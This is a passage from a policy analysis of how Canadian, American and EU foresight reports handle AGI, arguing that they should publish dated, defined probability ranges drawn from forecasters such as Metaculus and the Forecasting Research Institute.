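The researchers answer that acting now costs little compared with what is at stake, and that governments may need to carry out the measures for every scenario as soon as possible. But some of these measures conflict. For AI Stall, they recommend removing regulatory barriers to promote rapid adoption, while for Precarious Precipice they recommend joint international limits, if needed, on how much of society AI may automate. Canada could encourage adoption now and only draft the limits, but that would treat AI Stall as more urgent, which is a judgement about likelihood that nobody has written down.

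A poll of the participants would have helped, because the gap between the intelligence officials' answers and the AI researchers' could have been revealing. The Chatham House Rule would have made it easier for officials to answer frankly. The average answer wouldn't have meant much, since thirty people who agreed to spend a day on advanced AI are not a representative sample.

### 35 disruptions and one survey

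For *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), Policy Horizons Canada drew up a list of 35 events and conditions that could disrupt Canadian life, then asked outsiders and officials to rate each one from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" ranked sixth when the two scores were combined. It ranked tenth for likelihood and outside the top ten for impact. On average, respondents thought it could happen in six years, or around 2030.

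The description is much tamer than the title, which suggests a machine out of control. It says that AI develops rapidly and spreads everywhere, society can't keep up, and people don't widely understand where and how AI is being used. One could have argued in 2024 that this had already happened. The longer discussion covers privacy, bias, fake content, demand for electricity and water, and AI that exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Policy Horizons Canada's document never mentions AGI, so it is at level 1, and its rating for AI can't be used as a rating for AGI.

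A government answer to a question in Parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, explains how Policy Horizons produced the ratings. It sent the survey to about 2,000 people in its own network, and 491 replied, 258 of whom worked for the federal government. Policy Horizons had chosen the people it surveyed for expertise in at least one of the fields that the disruptions covered, but it asked them to assess all 35, so a hospital funding specialist's rating of AI counted as much as a computer scientist's.

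The questions also make the answers hard to interpret:

- The likelihood scale ran from low to high with no percentages attached. One person's 4 could mean 60% and another's 90%, the same problem that Sherman Kent had with "serious possibility".
- The likelihood question had no deadline. Respondents gave a time separately, so nobody can work out how likely they thought AI was to run wild by 2030.
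- They were asked when each disruption "could" occur, which is usually earlier than when someone expects it.
- The longest time they could choose was "10 or more years", which counted as 10.

The last of these, the 10-year cap on answers, would matter most for AGI. Suppose half the respondents thought AGI could come in four years and the other half in forty. The survey would have recorded the second group's answer as 10 and produced an average of seven years, which no respondent believed. The cap also explains why Policy Horizons Canada could report that no disruption was expected ten or more years away, since the average could reach 10 only if every respondent chose the maximum.

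Even so, unlike most of the foresight reports discussed so far, the survey put AI on the same scale as ecosystem collapse and failing hospitals, so a minister could see roughly how a few hundred informed people ranked them. It was also cheap. The software licence cost $2,192, according to the openparliament.ca record, though three analysts also worked on the project for about 11 months. Adding a 36th question, on AGI, would have cost almost nothing.

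Policy Horizons was willing to cover extreme or awkward subjects, since its list includes a world war, homemade bioweapons and civil war in the United States. It also picked out eight disruptions that it thought the survey had underrated, none of which is about AI. It noted that people sometimes treat a high-impact event as improbable because it is too difficult to imagine or prepare for, and AGI fits that description rather well.

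### AI in 2035, still making mistakes

The unit then ran a project on the future of AI with other departments. The first result was Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025), which presents ten insights on matters that might be "beyond the horizon". Their headings cover topics such as privacy, bias, trust, smaller models that run on phones, and data about children. None of the headings is about AGI, but the text under them could still discuss it, so the report's level is unsettled.

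Policy Horizons Canada's report was already dated when it came out in February 2025. It described GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, as "currently" considered the most powerful general-purpose AI, although OpenAI had since released the considerably more capable o1. Official reports take a long time to write and approve, and in this field a year's delay can mean that a forecast starts from an outdated view of what AI can do.

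A year later came four scenarios. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, which puts it at level 1, and it gives no likelihoods. The unit presents the scenarios as plausible futures and says they are not predictions or forecasts. They come with comic strips and invented documents, two of them dated 2035:

- In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and software track people constantly, and a school dashboard tells a mother how much her son fidgets.
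- In "Wired for connection", people fall in love with AI companions and let AI agents vet their friends.
- In "Algorithms in the shadows", institutions rely on AI that doesn't work properly, and a park has to warn hikers not to trust its advice about bears.
- In "Automation's ripples and riptides", AI changes most jobs without fully automating them, and a company that laid off its staff begs them to come back.

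These four scenarios differ in which part of life AI disrupts but hardly in how capable AI has become, and all four could come true at once. In the last two, people spend much of their time correcting AI's errors or suffering from them. That would be surprising in 2035 if AGI had arrived in 2030, so the scenarios imply that it hadn't. A department that tested a policy against all four might think it had covered the range of possible futures when it had tested only one level of AI capability.

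The omission can't be due to ignorance, because Policy Horizons staff ran two of the discussion groups at the Ottawa workshop eleven months before the scenarios appeared. They may have thought that the workshop had dealt with AGI, since the unit describes its scenarios as complementing other work on AI across the government. There is a good case for dividing the work this way, because Canadian departments can do something about insurance pricing and lonely people's attachment to chatbots, and a workshop on human extinction won't cover them. But Policy Horizons Canada doesn't tell readers that AGI has been left to others, and the workshop report doesn't represent the government's views.

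### The European Union's reports

The EU has two regular series of foresight reports. The European Strategy and Policy Analysis System (ESPAS), through which the EU's institutions do foresight together, publishes global trends reports that look one or two decades ahead. The European Commission has published its own Strategic Foresight Reports since 2020, each on a theme such as resilience. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, supplies evidence for this kind of work. How these bodies treat AGI is unsettled, so this report assigns no level to their reports. The missing level does not imply that they leave AGI out.

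EU law regulates "general-purpose AI models", which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The category includes systems already on sale, most of which fall well short of human ability at many tasks. European statements about the spread of general-purpose AI therefore refer to existing technology, although they can be mistaken for statements about AGI.

The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, gave a date for something close to AGI in a May 2025 speech on the EU budget. She said that AI had once been expected to approach human reasoning only around 2050, but that this was now expected in 2026. "Approach" and "reasoning" are both vague, and the claim comes from a speech rather than a foresight report. Still, it is much bolder than any claim in the Canadian documents, and a foresight unit would be well placed to check it.

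### A whole workshop or a single line

The workshop group that discussed an American-controlled superintelligence saw nuclear war as the first danger, because a rival might attack before the gap in power grew too wide. The group added that even a false belief that a country was close to superintelligence could trigger such a war. These findings are more useful to a defence planner than the statement in *Global Trends 2040* that AGI's emergence is "unclear".

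The drawback of a dedicated exercise is that much of it takes AGI for granted. Participants discuss what would happen after AGI arrives and give little attention to whether it will. The choice of participants and organisers can also bias the result. CIGI ran the workshop through an initiative to reduce global risks from AI, and people who doubt that such risks exist are less likely to spend a day discussing them. The workshop's conclusions may still be right, but 30 such people taking superintelligence seriously is weak evidence that it is near.

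An exercise devoted to AGI also gives officials nothing to compare it with. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list pandemics, trade crises and wars among the events that could alter their scenarios, then mostly set them aside to keep the exercise simple. Officials could leave such a workshop convinced that AGI matters enormously and still not know whether to spend the next million dollars on AI or on fighting wildfires. A general report can help with that choice, but only if it covers AGI.

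When a general report mentions AGI, it tends to do so in only one place, and the chapters on jobs, trade and defence leave it out. The American council, for example, defined AGI in its technology chapter and then built five scenarios without it. To avoid this, the editors would have to ask each chapter's writers what they would change if AGI arrived halfway through the period the report covers. Canada could do this fairly easily, because the foresight unit that writes its general reports has already helped to run a workshop on that question.

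## Whether foresight reports should give probabilities for AGI

Official foresight reports would be more useful if they included a probability for AGI, as long as it was a range and came with a definition of AGI and a deadline. The main difficulty is that the available outside forecasts differ widely. In 2026 a panel of AI experts gave answers that make AGI by 2050 "unlikely" on the American scale, while forecasters on the website Metaculus gave even odds of AGI by late 2032.

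### A year left out of a title

Gregory Treverton, the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, wrote that the council left a year out of the title of its 2017 *Global Trends* because a year "conveys a false precision". He used "long term" to mean the next several decades.

He had a point, since nobody can know whether a trend will take 18 years or 25 to play out. But leaving out the year made the report harder to check without expressing the uncertainty any better. If a warning about jobs covers "the next several decades", a reader in 2037 can't tell whether it was wrong or just early. The council also didn't apply the principle very strictly. The same report has an annex of five-year forecasts for each region, and the next edition has 2040 in its title.

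Like the British objection to figures, the complaint is much weaker against a broad range such as 20 to 45%. Readers' interpretations vary much more when a report uses words without numbers. In a test that DesPardes' *How Not To Predict The Future* attributes to Sherman Kent, 23 NATO analysts converted phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. One took "probable" to mean 30%, and another took it to mean 80%. If a report said that AGI would "probably" arrive by 2040, two such readers could both agree but want very different budgets.

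Some policymakers have asked for probabilities. In 1973 Henry Kissinger described policymaking as "making complicated bets about the future" and said he would like estimates of the odds, according to *Geopolitical Forecasting How the U.S. Government Can Learn to See the Future* (Ciocca, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021).

### Horowitz and Tetlock's criticism of Global Trends

In September 2012 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for scoring experts' predictions, published an article on *Global Trends* in *Foreign Policy*. Their department, Penn Political Science, lists it as "Trending Upward". They wondered whether the council could do better by assigning "more explicit, testable, and accurate probabilities to possible futures". The Monkey Cage's *Improving Intelligence Forecasting* (2012) reprints the passage.

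Horowitz and Tetlock argued for numerical forecasts mainly because forecasters who give numbers can find out how accurate they were and adjust, according to the extract in Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard often impossible*. They admitted that this takes great patience, because long-range forecasts may take decades to score.

Numerical probabilities make it easier to compare forecasts once the outcome is known. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. If AGI arrived before a deadline, a forecaster who had given it a 40% chance would score 0.36, and one who had given it 25% would score about 0.56. On ODNI's scale both would have written "unlikely", so a reader who had only that word couldn't tell which forecaster did better.

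A single score means little, though. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* describes a prediction market that put a 75% chance on the US Supreme Court striking down President Obama's health care law. The court upheld the law and a journalist called the forecast wrong, although the market had left a 25% chance of the law being upheld. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so its date will never be enough to judge a forecaster. A foresight report would also have to include forecasts of several smaller milestones that come sooner.

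Horowitz and Tetlock wrote that most experts forecasting five years ahead do only marginally better than "dart-throwing chimps", and they doubted that anyone could beat chance by much over 15 to 20 years. Poor accuracy is no reason to prefer words to numbers, even though it seems to undercut their proposal. Analysts who know too little to put AGI at 20 to 45% also know too little to call it unlikely.

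They answered that even a small improvement would be worth paying for. They would have recommended that the council run forecasting experiments even if they were 80 or 90% confident that there was no room for improvement, because governments make decisions worth billions of dollars. Duck of Minerva's *Can’t stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a blog post on international relations, questions whether policymakers get much from *Global Trends*, and therefore whether spending millions on better accuracy makes sense. This doubt was reasonable in 2012, but it's weaker for AGI today because outside groups already collect forecasts that official authors can read for free.

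The two scholars also thought the exercise worthwhile even if it hardly improved anyone's knowledge of the future. Giddy Minds' *analyzing the future* (2012) quotes them pointing out that the exercise puts analysts in touch with outsiders and makes policymakers think about long-term trends. Asking for numbers wouldn't interfere with either benefit. The council could have asked every AI specialist it consulted for a probability of AGI and published the spread of answers.

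In a 2015 class (Edge, 2015), Tetlock described going to Washington the year before to talk to the council and the Director of National Intelligence about scoring forecasts. He said such ideas were still "quite radical, even revolutionary" in much of the intelligence community. The next *Global Trends* gave no probability for AGI.

### An event that has never happened

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened before. An insurer, for example, can count past house fires. Forecasters can't do the same for AGI because there are no past arrivals to count.

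They can still choose a substitute. The simple rule about runs of failure, which gave a 24% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2040, is one. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, summarise a 2023 review by the research group Epoch AI of more elaborate models. Some of these treat AI research as a series of attempts and use the growth of inputs such as computing power to estimate the chance of success. Others estimate how much computing AGI would need by comparison with the human brain or with evolution. Epoch AI combined the models and, separately, a set of forecasts in which people had simply used their judgement:

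| AGI or similarly transformative AI by | Models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 8% | About 25% |
| 2050 | About 27% | About 57% |
| 2100 | About 54% | About 88% |

The models' probability for 2050 falls under "unlikely" on ODNI's scale, while that of the judgement-based forecasts falls under "likely". Epoch AI's staff chose the weights for both columns subjectively, and the figures predate several years of fast progress in AI.

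AGI can be given a probability without a base rate, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. An official report could print both columns. Planners would learn that the experts disagree widely and that neither method supports ignoring AGI in a report that runs to 2050.

### What outside forecasters estimate

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, along with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

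- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

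These medians don't show how much the experts disagreed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

Metaculus's test is stricter in one respect, because its "first general AI system" also needs robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. The system must pass a long Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and do well in exams and coding problems. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a median date of October 2032 from about 1,900 forecasters.

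The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts several milestones instead of a single AGI milestone. One is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that in November 2026 all the group's forecasters expected this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. A later milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, is closer to AGI. The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that the forecasters gave it a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Zvi thinks the automated researcher has a slightly less than even chance of arriving in 2027.

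In a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, Negele and colleagues find a "plausible window" for AGI between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. They reviewed about 300 sources and found no shortage of data, chips or electricity that would clearly stop progress. They give no probability for the window, so it would be hard to call it wrong if AGI came in 2045.

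The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for which many governments nominated experts, similarly describes three plausible courses for AI progress to 2030: slowing, continuing at its current rate or accelerating sharply. These scenarios help officials choose cases to plan for, but the report doesn't give their probabilities.

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027", which is harder to compare with these forecasts. The Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) points out that this prediction has no definition, although Benaich scores his predictions every year. Benaich counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

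| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agrees that affordable AI beats top professionals in every desk job | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a long Turing test, exams, coding problems and a robotics task | 50% by October 2032 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
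| Negele and colleagues | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | "Plausible" in 2030–2040 or earlier |

Recent forecasting results give some reason to lean towards the earlier dates. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with AI's actual progress over 18 months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. But 18 months is a short period, and a forecaster who underestimates progress on near-term benchmarks can still be right about 2050.

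Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fastest forecasts are badly off. Using data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, he finds that it handles much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. He uses little data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published enough detail, but the AI Futures Project's November forecast relied most on a METR report about Anthropic. The two sides are thus partly looking at different companies, and a government with access to internal data from all three could better judge which side is right.

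### Turning the estimates into official words

The panel gave its dates on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, so readers have to multiply each conditional probability by 80%, the chance that it does, before comparing the result with an intelligence estimate.

| AGI by | Chance if it comes before 2100 | Overall chance | US term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | About 20% | Between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" |
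| 2050 | 50% | About 40% | "Unlikely" |
| 2065 | 75% | About 60% | "Likely" |

These figures are approximate, because multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the products. For example, one expert on a panel of three might give a 95% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that it comes by 2050. The second might give 80% and 90%, and the third 50% and 20%. The medians would be 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' overall chances of AGI by 2050 would be about 48%, 72% and 10%, so the median would be 48%, or "roughly even chance". The institute could avoid the problem by asking each expert directly for the chance of AGI by 2050.

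The Metaculus median corresponds to a different word on ODNI's scale. If there is a 50% chance of AGI by October 2032, the chance by 2050 must be higher. With 17 more years, it is presumably well above 55%, where ODNI's "likely" begins. The exact figure depends on how the forecasters distribute probability over later dates.

So an official could honestly report that AGI by 2050 is "unlikely" or "likely", depending on the source. Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be worse than a good hospital manager, or exceed the panel's cost limit. Another system could do every desk job very well but fail Metaculus's test of building a model car. Because neither definition includes the other, nobody can work out how much of the gap is real disagreement about AI.

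The panel's question also concerned whether most panelists would *agree* that AGI exists, and that agreement might come years after the first such system appears. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP* after commenters noticed that the paper had mishandled one.

The word "unlikely" is a poor way to report 40%. Many ministers would take it to mean that they can leave AGI for later, which is a good reason to print the range next to the word.

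### When a number moves policy

Officials may fear that readers would take a published probability as policy. If the National Intelligence Council wrote that AGI was likely by 2035, newspapers would probably report that the US government expected it, even if the report included a disclaimer. Foreign governments might react too.

Leaving out a probability doesn't prevent later papers from overstating a report's claims. The Canadian workshop gave no probability, but a later policy paper turned its warning about a possibility into something much closer to a forecast. A government also can't avoid acting on some view of the odds. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* makes the general point that every policy is a claim about the future. A ministry that spends nothing to prepare for AGI is acting as if AGI were very improbable or very distant, and a published estimate would let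 others challenge that assumption.

The *Duck of Minerva* post raises a harder problem: a forecast can change what it predicts. If officials read that AGI is likely by 2035 and restrict AI development, it may not arrive by then, and the forecast will look wrong even if it was right when they read it. The remedy is to state the policy assumption, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown. If governments then slow development, the outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was right. Official reports could include a second estimate for that case.

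The post also warns that officials may come to trust long-range forecasts too much and react in ways that do harm. Numbers for AGI are especially risky in this respect because they move so quickly:

- The AI Futures Project's Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028 within a few months, according to Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
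- In August the group had hardly changed its dates, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported. By November, Eli Lifland had moved his median for the automated researcher from about 2030 to 2027.
- The Metaculus median was about 50 years away in 2020 and had fallen to 2031 by late 2024. In early 2026 it was 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026), so it doesn't always move closer.

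If the council had used the Metaculus figure in its 2021 edition, it would have given readers a median date of around 2070. Most forecasters would now call that far too late, and it might have reassured people who should have been preparing. But readers could now use that date to see how much opinion has changed since 2021, which they can't do with the word "unclear".

A report published every four to six years is poorly suited to giving a probability for AGI, because the estimate can change in three months. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) published an argument that forecasts for government should be numerical and continuously updated. A foresight report could explain the definition of AGI and the reasoning behind the estimate, and a web page could give the latest estimate.

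### Scenarios with measurable signs

Probabilities don't help with an event that nobody has imagined. Horowitz told The Washington Times (2012) that people inside and outside the intelligence community had seen the growing threat from groups such as terrorists before the attacks of September 2001, but that *Global Trends 2015* had lacked imagination. Scenarios are good for imagining such events, and a debate over whether each scenario deserves 10% or 15% could easily distract planners from thinking about how they would respond to it.

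But AGI is no longer hard to imagine, and reports can use both scenarios and probabilities. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) reported on a proposal to combine the two. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, tried this in *Future Indices*. It described three ways technology and security might develop over five years, then asked a crowd of forecasters about trends that would point towards one scenario or another.

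For AGI, a report might include one scenario in which progress slows and another in which AI takes over most AI research. It would forecast something that should differ between the two, such as the share of research projects at leading companies that AI completes alone by 2029, but it wouldn't give either scenario a probability. As that share became known, planners could see which scenario the world was moving towards.

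Authors can also put the predictions in the scenario itself. The AI Futures Project did this in *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. Three of the official scenario sets discussed so far look ahead to 2030, but none gives readers a similar way to see which scenario is diverging from events.

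### A statement that readers could check

A checkable statement needs a definition, a deadline, a likelihood, a level of confidence and some indicators. The following example is invented, including its figures:

> If governments do not restrict its development, AGI is unlikely (20–45%) to exist by the end of 2040. AGI here means AI on sale to the public that does at least 90% of the tasks in every desk-based occupation as well as a competent professional, at no more than five times the cost. We have low confidence in this forecast because the main forecasting methods produce very different estimates. We would raise the estimate if, by 2030, AI could complete month-long projects without help in most large firms, and lower it if AI still needed close supervision on week-long projects. We will publish a revised estimate every March.

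The likelihood and the confidence are in separate sentences, as ODNI requires. The definition adapts the Forecasting Research Institute's but sets a lower standard of performance. People could still argue in 2040 about whether AI had met the definition, so the report should also name in advance the group that will decide.

The indicators matter most in the early years, when the main estimate can't yet be scored. METR's measurements of task length are an obvious candidate. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours, compared with 1.5 hours when the survey began. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. One such result proves little, but several in a row would show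 officials that their experts were too cautious.

Software tests can give overly optimistic results, as Naam argues, so the indicators should also include ordinary work in ordinary firms. The speed of AI research would be another useful indicator, because a large increase might bring AGI much sooner. According to Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic withheld the analysis of what might slow this progress.

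Outside forecasters have to work around gaps like that. Government analysts might get the missing pages, by law or by agreement, and use them to revise their estimate without publishing the company's secrets. Readers would have to trust the analysts about those pages, but could still check the estimate when its deadline came.
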